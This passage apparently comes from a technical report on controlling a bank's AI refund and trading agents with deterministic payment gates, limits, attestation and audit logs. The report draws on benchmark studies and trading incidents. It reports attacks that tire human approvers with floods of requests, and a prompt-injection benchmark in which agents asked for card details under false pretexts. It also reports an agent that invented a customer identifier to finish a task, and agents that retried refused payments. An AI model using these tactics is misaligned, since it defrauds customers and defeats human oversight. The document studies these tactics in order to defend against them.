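When none of this works, an employee has to take over. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history with all the feedback the agent received. A bank can't do this for every refusal. Suppose 20 requests a day need approval because they exceed £2,000, and the gate refuses another 100 for other reasons. At five minutes each, the approvals take employees less than two hours a day. Sending them the other 100 as well would increase that to ten hours.

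### Approvals that staff wave through

Long queues are expensive and can make approval meaningless. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a short session of 18 scripted actions representing one day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40.3%. They approved about a third even when the most often approved action, a call to confirm a flight, is excluded.

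These people spent about eight seconds on each decision and less than two and a half minutes in total, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the result. Some may have liked the extra actions. Another group set rules in advance and then received only 10.9 approval requests on average, but they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups did not see exactly the same requests, but the result gives no reason to think that fewer requests are enough to make people careful. Bank staff have training and a written policy, so they may do much better.

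Fatigue probably matters more in longer sessions. A vendor blog post by Hyrax describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic uses this figure to support its own automated review, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably harmless.

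*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited. In its model, a person who has to approve hundreds of routine requests may miss a malicious one that she would have caught among five. This result was calculated, not tested on people, but it suggests that a fraudster could make the refund agent send dozens of harmless requests before the fraudulent one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers. A bank should therefore limit how many approvals the agent can request in an hour.

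Approvers may also need information that the action itself doesn't contain, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A £3,000 refund can look reasonable until the approver learns that the bank paid the same customer £3,000 for the same complaint last week, so the approval screen should show earlier payments.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. A bank can also plant improper requests in the queue, with the gate set to discard them whatever the reviewer decides. The share of planted requests that reviewers refuse is a better measure of how carefully they check than the approval rate, because even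 a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when nearly every request is proper.

### When a language model does the checking

A bank might hope to replace some of these reviewers with a second language model. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of check on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. It compared a plain agent with two designs that added a planner and a verifier. In one of these two designs, the verifier was also given the company's rules. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. Within a run, the same language model planned, acted and checked.

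Sah and colleagues distinguish success from safe success, which means reaching the right final result without breaking a rule. The safe success rate is the share of runs that do this. An agent that refunds the right amount but skips the required step of identifying the customer has succeeded, but not safely. The table compares the plain agent with the design whose verifier was given the rules.

| Model and tasks | Success, plain → checked | Safe success, plain → checked | Tokens, compared with plain |
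|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%. Safe success was no higher without the check, so the check did not cause the low rates. The check mainly increased token use, because the planner and verifier made extra calls to the model and the conversation grew longer. Sah and colleagues call this the verifier tax. A gate that is ordinary software does not add these model calls.

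Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals. That figure comes from one model in retail, and it counts proposals, not runs, so an agent can have several proposals intercepted and still break a rule. The verifier's instructions also left a large gap, because they told it always to approve searches for a customer's identity, and the most common violation in retail was inventing an identifier. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give her details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search worked, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The refund agent's gate avoids this problem by taking the customer number from the case record.

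The agent could try again after a rejection, but after three in a row the system accepted its last proposal. This happened in only 28 runs, and only one of those succeeded, so it hardly affected the results. In a bank, though, this rule would defeat the limit, because an agent could get a forbidden payment through by proposing it repeatedly. More retries would not have helped either. The verifier returned the same reason each time in the 28 runs, which suggests that the agent was stuck. A bank should allow one or two corrections and then stop the agent or call an employee.

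### LeanGuard's results

LeanGuard's gate is deterministic, so repeating a request doesn't change the result. Sankar and colleagues tested it with five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Each model attempted every task once without a gate, once with bare refusals and once with explained refusals, which named the failed rule and gave a hint.

| | No gate | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
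|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Calls stopped | none | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the gate executes only what its rules permit, and LeanGuard's theorem covers that decision. The experiment is more informative about how the gate affects task completion. Refusals without explanations reduced the number of completed tasks by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.007). With explanations, the loss was 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.21). A real loss remains possible, since a rough 95% range for the effect runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about one.

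The loss was larger than average in retail, where returns and refunds most resemble the refund agent's work. The task completion rate there fell by 7.9 percentage points even with explanations, while results in airlines and telecoms improved slightly. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that let agents modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own rule. A bank that adds a safety margin to its limits could see a similar effect.

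Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In a direct attack the harmful request comes from the user, and in an indirect attack it is hidden in material the agent reads. For these tests the gate let agents read records but not change anything.

| DTap tasks | Legitimate tasks completed, without gate → with gate | Successful direct attacks, without gate → with gate |
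|---|---|---|
| All seven areas | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |
| Telecoms | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |

The gate cut the overall success rate of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. These rates exclude runs without a verdict, which made up about 14% of the runs with the gate. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely involve writes, the gate stopped most attacks without reducing legitimate task completion. No attacks succeeded in finance, but that result means much less because the agents there could not complete any legitimate tasks either. The refund agent has to make payments, so its gate cannot bar all writes.

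With the gate in place, 289 attacks still succeeded, but the gate did not admit a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from the agent's text, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. In customer-service and travel tasks where the benchmark scored only the text, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the gate and 41.0% without it.

### What a bank should measure in a trial

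The difference between Sah and colleagues' 5% and LeanGuard's 70.9% cannot be credited to the deterministic gate. Only the 5% is a safe success rate, and the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a violation. Even without a check, Sah and colleagues' agents completed fewer than 30% of their tasks, compared with 72.7% for the agents in the LeanGuard study.

Sankar and colleagues ran one closer comparison, in which ToolSafe, which uses a trained guard model, checked the same Qwen models on the same tasks. With ToolSafe, a forbidden call took effect in 22 of 1,390 runs, compared with 28 without any guard and none with LeanGuard. Agents using ToolSafe completed 71.6% of the tasks, about the same as those using LeanGuard with explanations. Like the comparison with Progent, this one favours LeanGuard, but it suggests that a deterministic gate need not block much more useful work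 than a guard model does.

A bank needs its own figures. It can run past complaints through the agent on a copy of its payment system, once without the gate and once with each response to refusals that it is considering. Employees first decide the right outcome of each complaint. The bank then measures:

- the safe success rate, counting breaches of rules that the gate does not contain as well as those it does
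- how many proper requests the gate refuses
- how often the agent corrects a refused request, and how often it repeats it or tries to get around the rule
- how many cases go to employees, and how long each takes
- how many planted improper requests the approvers refuse, early and late in a shift
- the tokens and time used for each case

The bank should report these figures separately for each kind of complaint, because an average can hide a loss like the one in retail. It should also run each case several times and count the cases in which every run succeeds, as Anand and colleagues did, since customers with the same complaint should get the same result.

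The trial has to be large enough to detect a loss that matters. If the agent handles 90% of cases properly without the gate, the bank needs about 3,800 separate cases with the gate and another 3,800 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 88%. At 2,000 cases a day, that fall would mean 40 more cases a day that go wrong or end up with an employee. Tests of attacks should use the same permissions that the agent will have in service, because an agent that cannot make payments during the test cannot be tricked into paying the wrong person.

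## Calculating the loss that stays possible within the limits

A trial shows roughly how often the agent makes payments it should not. The bank also needs to know the most it could lose through such payments, even if a fraudster controls every request. It can calculate this maximum loss from the limits alone, without assuming anything about the model.

### The refund agent's remaining loss

In the worst case, every payment the agent makes is improper and the bank recovers none of the money. The bank then loses at most £50,000 in 24 hours. For longer periods, it divides the time into blocks of 24 hours and counts an incomplete block as a full one:

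```
remaining loss = number of separate caps
                 × cap per 24 hours
                 × (hours until the agent stops / 24, rounded up)
```

If misuse goes unnoticed for 72 hours, one agent can lose 3 × £50,000 = £150,000. It could pay out £50,000 in the first minute, another £50,000 when those payments drop out of the total a day later, and a third £50,000 the day after that. At 72 hours a fourth £50,000 becomes available, and the agent could pay it all out at once. Part of a day therefore counts as a whole day in the calculation, since stopping the agent even one hour late could cost another £50,000.

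The time runs from the first improper payment until the agent can no longer pay, which includes the time needed to shut it down. This may take longer than 72 hours. If misuse starts at 17:00 on the Friday before a bank holiday and staff next review the payments at 09:00 on Tuesday, 88 hours have passed and the possible loss is £200,000. Customers may not raise the alarm sooner, because people who receive refunds they aren't owed have little reason to complain. A review every 24 hours would cut the possible loss to £100,000 rather than £50,000, because stopping the agent takes at least a few more minutes and a second 24-hour block would already have begun. With a review every 12 hours, the bank would have another 12 hours to stop the agent before the loss could exceed £50,000.

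This maximum is much larger than the loss the bank should expect on an ordinary day. After 3,000 test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, if improper payments are no larger than the others, the expected loss is at most £50 a day on £50,000 of payments. The bank can use this smaller figure to budget for ordinary errors, but it should use the maximum to decide whether it can afford to run the agent, because an attacker tries to make every payment improper.

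The approval requirement doesn't reduce the maximum loss, because an attacker can use up the day's £50,000 with 25 payments of £2,000 that no employee sees. If the gate adds up the payments in each case before applying the threshold, the attacker needs 25 cases but can still take the same total. The bank could add a lower cap for payments that nobody has approved, such as £20,000 in any 24 hours. An attacker could then take at most £60,000 in 72 hours without an employee's approval. Taking the full £150,000 would require at least nine approved payments, because no payment can exceed £10,000.

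### Forty agents and one cap

Suppose the bank runs forty refund agents. If each has its own cap of £50,000 per 24 hours, together they can lose £2 million in 24 hours and £6 million in 72. If they share one such cap, the most they can lose in 72 hours is still £150,000, provided the gate reserves each amount before paying it so that simultaneous requests cannot exceed the cap.

A shared cap of £50,000 a day may be too low for forty agents' legitimate work. If they need £200,000 a day between them, a shared cap of that size allows a loss of up to £600,000 in 72 hours, a tenth of the £6 million they could lose if each had its own £50,000 daily cap.

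The bank could also divide the shared cap into fixed parts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows stockbrokers to do this with the credit limits they set for customers. In an example from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), a broker splits a $1,000,000 limit into $200,000 for each of five trading venues. If the customer leaves one part unused, the broker may not raise another to make up for it. Fixed parts are safe because spending within each part keeps the total within the cap, without a shared running total. But each refund agent's part would be only £1,250, so the gate would block the £1,500 mortgage refund even if the other 39 agents had paid nothing that day.

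### Why a limit on orders does not limit losses in trading

A refund can cost the bank no more than the amount paid, but the loss on a trade depends on later prices. Suppose a trading agent may hold at most £10 million of shares and buys 100,000 shares at £100 each, which is within the limit. If the price then falls by 5%, the bank loses £500,000 without the agent doing anything more. A gate cannot prevent this loss because there is no tool call to refuse. For the same reason, it cannot make the bank pay refunds within five working days.

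A holding does at least have a maximum loss, since a share price cannot fall below zero. A short position does not. To take one, the agent sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later to return them. With *q* shares, a starting price *p* and a later price *p′*, the losses are:

```
holding:         q × (p − p′), never more than q × p
short position:  q × (p′ − p), with no maximum
```

If the agent sells 100,000 borrowed shares at £100 and the price rises to £300, buying them back costs £30 million, so the bank loses £20 million on a £10 million order. A bank that wants a fixed maximum loss therefore has to forbid short positions or hold something that covers the loss, whatever limit it sets on orders.

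A cap on the holding also doesn't limit losses that build up over time. The agent could sell after a 5% fall, buy another £10 million of shares and lose 5% again. After twenty such rounds it would have lost £10 million, and it could carry on. The bank can prevent this by giving the agent a separate account with a fixed sum, allowing no borrowing or short positions, and never topping it up automatically. The most the agent can then lose is the sum in the account, so a bank that can't afford to lose more than £500,000 can put in only that much.

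Traders often use a stop order to limit a loss. It tells the broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, but an ordinary stop order doesn't guarantee the sale price. Suppose the agent holds £10 million of shares priced at £100 each, with a stop at £95. If the shares sell at £95, the loss is £500,000. If bad news arrives overnight and trading opens at £80, they sell for about £80 and the loss is about £2 million. Adding a minimum price of £95 would prevent a sale at £80, but the bank would still own the shares and would lose more if the price kept falling.

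The weakness comes from selling at whatever price is available. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London broker explains that an order "at market price" is certain to execute but not at any particular price, and that a large one can itself move the price. In May 2018 the broker had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares for a client at the day's closing price, so the orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase and sent an order for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit, but noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction ended. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the broker lost $2.7 million.

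The exchange's limit had worked correctly on both orders. The loss arose because the broker then sent only part of a pair that was safe as a whole. A bank's gate for trades could cause similar losses if it allowed a purchase but refused the sale meant to offset it, so the gate should check such orders together. Even then, an exchange may execute one order but not the other.

### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

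US law has a rule specifically about limits on orders. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges and similar trading systems. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), it requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
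- orders whose price or size is outside suitable limits, or that appear to be duplicates

These financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The controls must act before an order reaches the market. The SEC requires brokers to count each order when they enter it, much as the refund agent's gate reserves an amount before paying it. One commenter on the draft rule wanted brokers to count only executed trades and block new orders once those trades exceeded the threshold. The SEC refused because automated systems can build up large exposures very quickly.

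The SEC lets brokers count orders at less than their full value if few of them normally execute. Suppose a broker counts £10 million of orders as £1 million because about a tenth usually execute. If all of them execute one day, its exposure is ten times what it counted. The discount is practical for firms that cancel most of their orders, and the SEC expects them to keep checking the model behind it. A bank that wants to prove a maximum exposure cannot use such a discount, because the proof would then depend on a forecast.

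The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers computer-generated orders as well as those a trader enters. An AI agent's orders would presumably count too. SEC staff let the broker set the threshold using reasonable business judgment, but the broker must be ready to show why it chose that amount and how the amount limits exposure. A proof can show that a gate rejects every order above $5 million, but not that $5 million was a sensible choice. The rule doesn't apply to the refund agent, which has no access to an exchange.

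### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The brokerage firm Knight Capital was already subject to Rule 15c3-5 when faulty software cost it more than $460 million. (Rashie's paper on the Lean-Agent Protocol presents the rule as a response to such failures, including Knight's, but the SEC had adopted it almost two years before Knight's loss.) The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

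The software was a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, a setting meant to activate the new code activated the old function on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the router kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled.

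In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, but the orders were correct at that point and the error arose afterwards. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A bank's gate would have the same weakness if it approved a £1,500 refund and another program then turned the refund into a series of payments, so the gate has to be the last program that can affect the amount.

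Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, positions of $2 million would have lost about $140,000. The real figure could have differed, but the limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss if it had been able to block orders.

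Staff also had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the disabled function, but nobody acted. Later, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function there too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

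### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker had several limits that could block orders but lacked the most important one. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

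Missing data helped to hide the mistake. The trader checked a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for the sale. The basket also triggered a soft limit of $100 million, but without the price data the warning could not show the basket's value. The trader could override this warning, whereas a fail-closed check would have refused the basket.

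The warning was one of 711 in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Hard limits on the individual orders had by then stopped $248 billion. Later controls in the trading system rejected or suspended another $170 billion. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after entering the basket, but the system had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million on them. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its London broker a total of £61.6 million, more than the trading loss.

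Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident.

That repair still allows large mistakes. A $4 billion limit is 69 times the size of the basket the trader meant to sell. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. At that rate, a mistaken $4 billion sale would cost about $137 million, almost three times the actual loss. Other controls might well stop such a sale sooner, but a firm that sets a limit high enough for its largest legitimate order has to calculate what a mistake of that size would cost.

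The two firms' limits failed in different ways:

| Firm | Limit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | capital threshold for the whole firm | missing |
| Knight | checks for erroneous orders | misplaced, before the router |
| Knight | $2 million on one account | could not block orders |
| Citigroup | hard limit on a whole basket | missing in London |
| Citigroup | $100 million warning on a basket | soft, and its warning lacked the value |
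| Citigroup | $2 billion on each order | hard but too high; cut to $250 million afterwards |
| Citigroup | suspension of a stock after a large price move | loosened from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and not reviewed |

Proving the code correct would have prevented few of these faults. Citigroup's hard limits did what their programmers intended, so engineers could have proved them correct and the loss would still have occurred. A proof could have found Knight's broken counter, but only if engineers had repeated the proof after moving the counter in 2005. The other faults were unsuitable limits, false data and orders that did not pass through a check that could stop them.

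### Harms that an amount does not measure

An agent can also do harm without paying or trading anything. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly tells 300 customers that they can close a savings account early without a charge, and each then pays a £200 charge. The customers lose £60,000, which the bank may have to repay, while the agent's running total of payments and trades remains at zero. Capping the number of customers the agent may advise before an employee reviews a sample would at least limit how many are misled.

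Wrongly refusing credit does not use up any allowance either. Rashie gives the example of a rule that an applicant's debt payments must be below 43% of her income. Suppose she earns £4,000 a month and pays £1,500 towards debts, which is 37.5%. If the agent reads her income as £3,000, the ratio becomes 50% and it refuses her. US law entitles her to specific and accurate reasons, and Rashie proposes that a language model should translate the failed rule into plain English. But if the letter said only that her debts were too high for her income, it would accurately report a wrong result. It should also state the income the bank used, so that she can spot the error.

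Disclosed data can't be taken back, and the amount paid can't measure this loss, because it is £0 whether the agent reveals one customer's records or a hundred thousand. The bank can instead calculate the maximum number of customers affected. If the agent can open at most 20 customers' files in any hour, it can expose at most 1,440 customers in 72 hours. This count is still a poor measure of harm, because disclosing a single address may endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner.

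Amount limits also don't distinguish between payments the bank can recall and those it can't. Davidovic and Tourpe see the main risk of agent payments as letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. One remedy is to hold payments for a period in which the bank can still cancel them. If the gate held every refund for 24 hours and the bank discovered misuse after 72, it could cancel the refunds requested in the last 24 hours, reducing its maximum loss from £150,000 to £100,000. Customers would wait an extra day for their money, so the bank might hold only refunds to recently changed accounts. The maximum loss would then stay at £150,000, although the most likely frauds might become harder.

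### When many firms' agents act alike

Firms trading in the same market can each stay within their own limits and still cause a loss together. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent that may sell up to $14 million of European shares, and all the agents sell the full amount when prices fall by 3%. Together they sell $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold by mistake. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes of Citigroup's sale. The FCA reports only that the fall coincided with the sale, and orders from 100 firms might be less concentrated. But no firm's gate would block any of these orders, and the resulting fall in prices could lead more agents to sell.

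Each firm's proof would remain valid because it covers only that firm's orders, but the price depends on everyone's. A bank should therefore calculate its trading losses using a price fall large enough to include the effect of other firms' selling. On a £10 million holding, assuming a 20% fall instead of a 5% one raises the calculated loss from £500,000 to £2 million.

In her speech on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. The danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from those their firms or public policy had set. She added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International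 Settlements on simulations that might show which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a crash. She did not propose a rule. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. That might reduce herding, but it depends on how the model behaves, so it could not provide the kind of guarantee a gate does.

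Other authorities had raised similar concerns. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had called for tighter safeguards on agents earlier in June. Six days before Breeden spoke, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), had put more emphasis on risks to the whole system in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see", pointing to its simulations and scenario analysis.

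In response to recent speeches by the Bank and the FCA, the law firm Burges Salmon said that "nothing specifically has just changed", though it found the regulators' message clearer than before. Its commentary is mainly about how individual firms should govern their agents and takes no position on market-wide switches.

Markets already have some safeguards of this kind, such as the US circuit breakers for single stocks that the SEC's staff mention. These respond to prices and do not require anyone to know why a price has moved. A switch for faulty AI would require someone to find the cause while prices were still falling. At Citigroup, the desk monitoring the orders phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why the market had dropped, and learned only after the cancellation that its own firm was involved. Regulators would have to search across many firms. To stop only the agents,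 they would also need a way to tell which orders came from agents.

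## Running, changing and stopping the agent, and showing the evidence to supervisors

The bank's proofs apply to one version of the gate and one set of rules, but the safety of the money depends on the program the bank's servers are running. Knight Capital's loss began on a server running different code from the other seven. The bank therefore has to show that the running gate is the one its engineers proved, and show it again after every change.

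### Matching the running gate to the proved one

Engineers prove properties of source code, the text that people write, but a server runs the file that a compiler produces from it. That file often includes incidental details, such as the time of compilation, so two people who compile the same source can get different files. In a reproducible build, engineers fix the compiler's version, its settings and every such detail so that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit.

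Two teams can then compile the gate on separate machines and compare the digests of the resulting files. If an intruder had altered the gate on one machine, the digests would differ. The comparison doesn't reveal a compiler bug, because both teams would get the same wrong file. To look for one, the bank can build the gate with a second compiler, if the language has one, and compare the two programs' answers on a large sample of requests.

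The rule set is a separate file that changes more often. Once the engineers have proved it and the head of complaints has approved it, they each sign its digest, or fingerprint, with a key that nobody else holds. The gate recalculates the digest whenever it loads the rules, and refuses every request if either signature fails.

A valid signature shows only that both people approved these rules at some point. Suppose version 6 set no limit on the amount in the hardship permission, and version 7 fixed this. The signatures on version 6 are still valid, so anyone who can restore an old backup could bring the flaw back. The gate should therefore record the highest version number it has loaded, keep that record where restoring a backup cannot overwrite it, and reject any lower version.

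These checks fail if somebody replaces the gate itself, because the replacement can report any digest its author likes. Hardware attestation moves the check to a chip in the server:

1. The bank's key service, a separate program that holds credentials, sends the server a random number.
2. The chip signs that number together with the digests of the gate and the rules that the server loaded. The signing key never leaves the chip.
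3. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digests with the approved ones.
4. If everything matches, the key service gives the gate a credential for the payment system that expires after an hour.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old answer. The last step makes attestation a control as well as a record, because a server running the wrong code never gets the means to pay. Knight's eighth server could not have sent an order under such a scheme.

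Attestation replaces trust in the bank's own administrators with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer has to protect its certificate keys, and the chip must not leak its own keys. Researchers have extracted such keys from some processors by attaching equipment to the server's memory, so the bank still has to control who can physically reach the machine. The digests describe what the server loaded, but an attacker might exploit a bug to change the program in memory afterwards. Restarting the gate every night from the approved files limits how long such a change can last. Attestation does not show that the gate is correct or that the bank's records are true.

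### Logs that reveal changes, and replaying past decisions

The bank also needs to know what the gate did last month. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the tool call
- every fact the gate read, with the version of the record it came from
- the time the gate used for the 24-hour total
- the digests of the gate and the rule set
- the answer, and the approval if there was one

The gate writes the entry before it sends the payment order, and refuses the payment if it cannot write. To make later changes visible, it links each entry to the one before:

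```
d1 = digest(entry 1)
d2 = digest(d1, entry 2)
d3 = digest(d2, entry 3)
```

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 to hide a £1,500 refund to a friend. The stored d2 no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. But if she can rewrite the whole file, she can recalculate all the digests. The bank should therefore send the latest digest every ten minutes to somebody outside her control, such as the external auditor. She can then alter at most the last ten minutes' entries without leaving a mismatch.

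The bank may one day be legally required to delete a customer's details, and deleting them from the log would break the chain. It can instead keep the details in a separate store and put only their digest in the log, calculated with a secret key so that nobody can guess the details from it. Deleting the details then leaves the chain intact, though nobody can fully replay any decision that used them.

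An independent team, such as internal audit, can replay the rest. It compiles its own copy of the gate, gives it the call, facts and time from each log entry, and compares its answers with the logged ones. This works because the gate is deterministic. The log already contains the language model's request, so the team doesn't have to rerun the model, which might write something different. At 2,000 requests a day and one millisecond each, a year's decisions take about 12 minutes to replay, so the team doesn't need to rely on a sample.

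Replaying the same program on the same facts cannot show that the facts were wrong, so the team should also recalculate them from the core banking system. If the log gives the agent's earlier payments as £31,200 but the core system's records add up to £33,700, the gate's total is missing £2,500, perhaps because a payment bypassed it. A second program, written by other people directly from the plain-English limits, is also worth running on past payments. It could reveal that the proved gate wrongly counts by calendar day, an error that every replay would repeat.

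Supervisors have started to ask for such records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the points it raises. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes end-to-end traceability as essential for settling disputes and investigating fraud as well as compliance.

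### Which changes void which part of the proof

A bank can use the four conditions of the proof to identify what each change to the agent affects, and therefore which proofs to redo. If it redid every proof after every change, it would soon stop doing them, but it can't skip them all, because it would then be relying on claims about a system it no longer runs.

| Change | What it can void | What still holds | What the bank redoes |
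|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool | the claim that every payment passes the gate, and the meaning of "pay" in the rules | the proof about the gate's code | the list of paths to the money, and the owner's review of the vocabulary |
| A new or amended rule | the solver's results for the rule set, and the owner's approval | the proof that the gate applies any rule set correctly | the queries, the boundary cases and both signatures |
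| A changed database field | the claim that the evidence is true | the proofs about the rules and the gate | a comparison of each field with known records |
| New code in the gate | the proof about the gate | the owner's approval of the rules | the proof, both builds and the approved digest |
| A new model | nothing in the proof | all four conditions | the tests of errors, attacks and refusals |

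The database field is the easiest to overlook, because the people who change it may never have heard of the gate. Suppose the gate takes amounts in pence, and another team changes the payments database to store pounds. Payments totalling £31,200 are now stored as 31,200, which the gate reads as £312. If the gate undercounts every earlier payment by a factor of 100, the agent could pay out nearly £5 million under a £50,000 limit. The proofs all remain valid, and the £10,000 limit on each payment still holds.

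A format check would not catch this, since both values are whole numbers. The bank can include a test record of exactly £1 in the database and have the gate read it before each decision. If the value is anything other than 100 pence, the gate refuses.

A new model leaves the proof intact only if nothing else changes with it. Suppliers often deliver a model with a new agent framework, which may include new tools with their own connections. Whether or not the tools change, the error rate measured with the old model no longer applies. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises that validation at one point in time may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications. A bank can't repeat its tests after a change it doesn't know about, so *Who Is Authorized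 to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) recommends contracts that oblige the vendor to tell the bank when it changes the model.

During an attack, the bank may need stricter rules within minutes. An SMT solver can prove that the new rules permit no payment that the old ones refused. If it does, every limit on payments that held before still holds, so the bank can install the change on one signature and review it later. A change that permits anything new should go through the full process first, even when someone wants a higher limit urgently.

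### Stopping as a limit of its own

The calculation of the remaining loss counts the hours until the agent can no longer pay, so the bank has to know that it can stop the agent and how long that takes. Stopping can be written as a fifth limit. Let send(r) mean that the gate sends request r to the payment system:

```
(5) always [ send(r) → (no stop) since start ]
```

The gate may send a payment only if somebody has started the agent and nobody has stopped it since. This rule is a safety property that the gate can enforce. The rule also fails closed, because an agent that nobody has started cannot pay.

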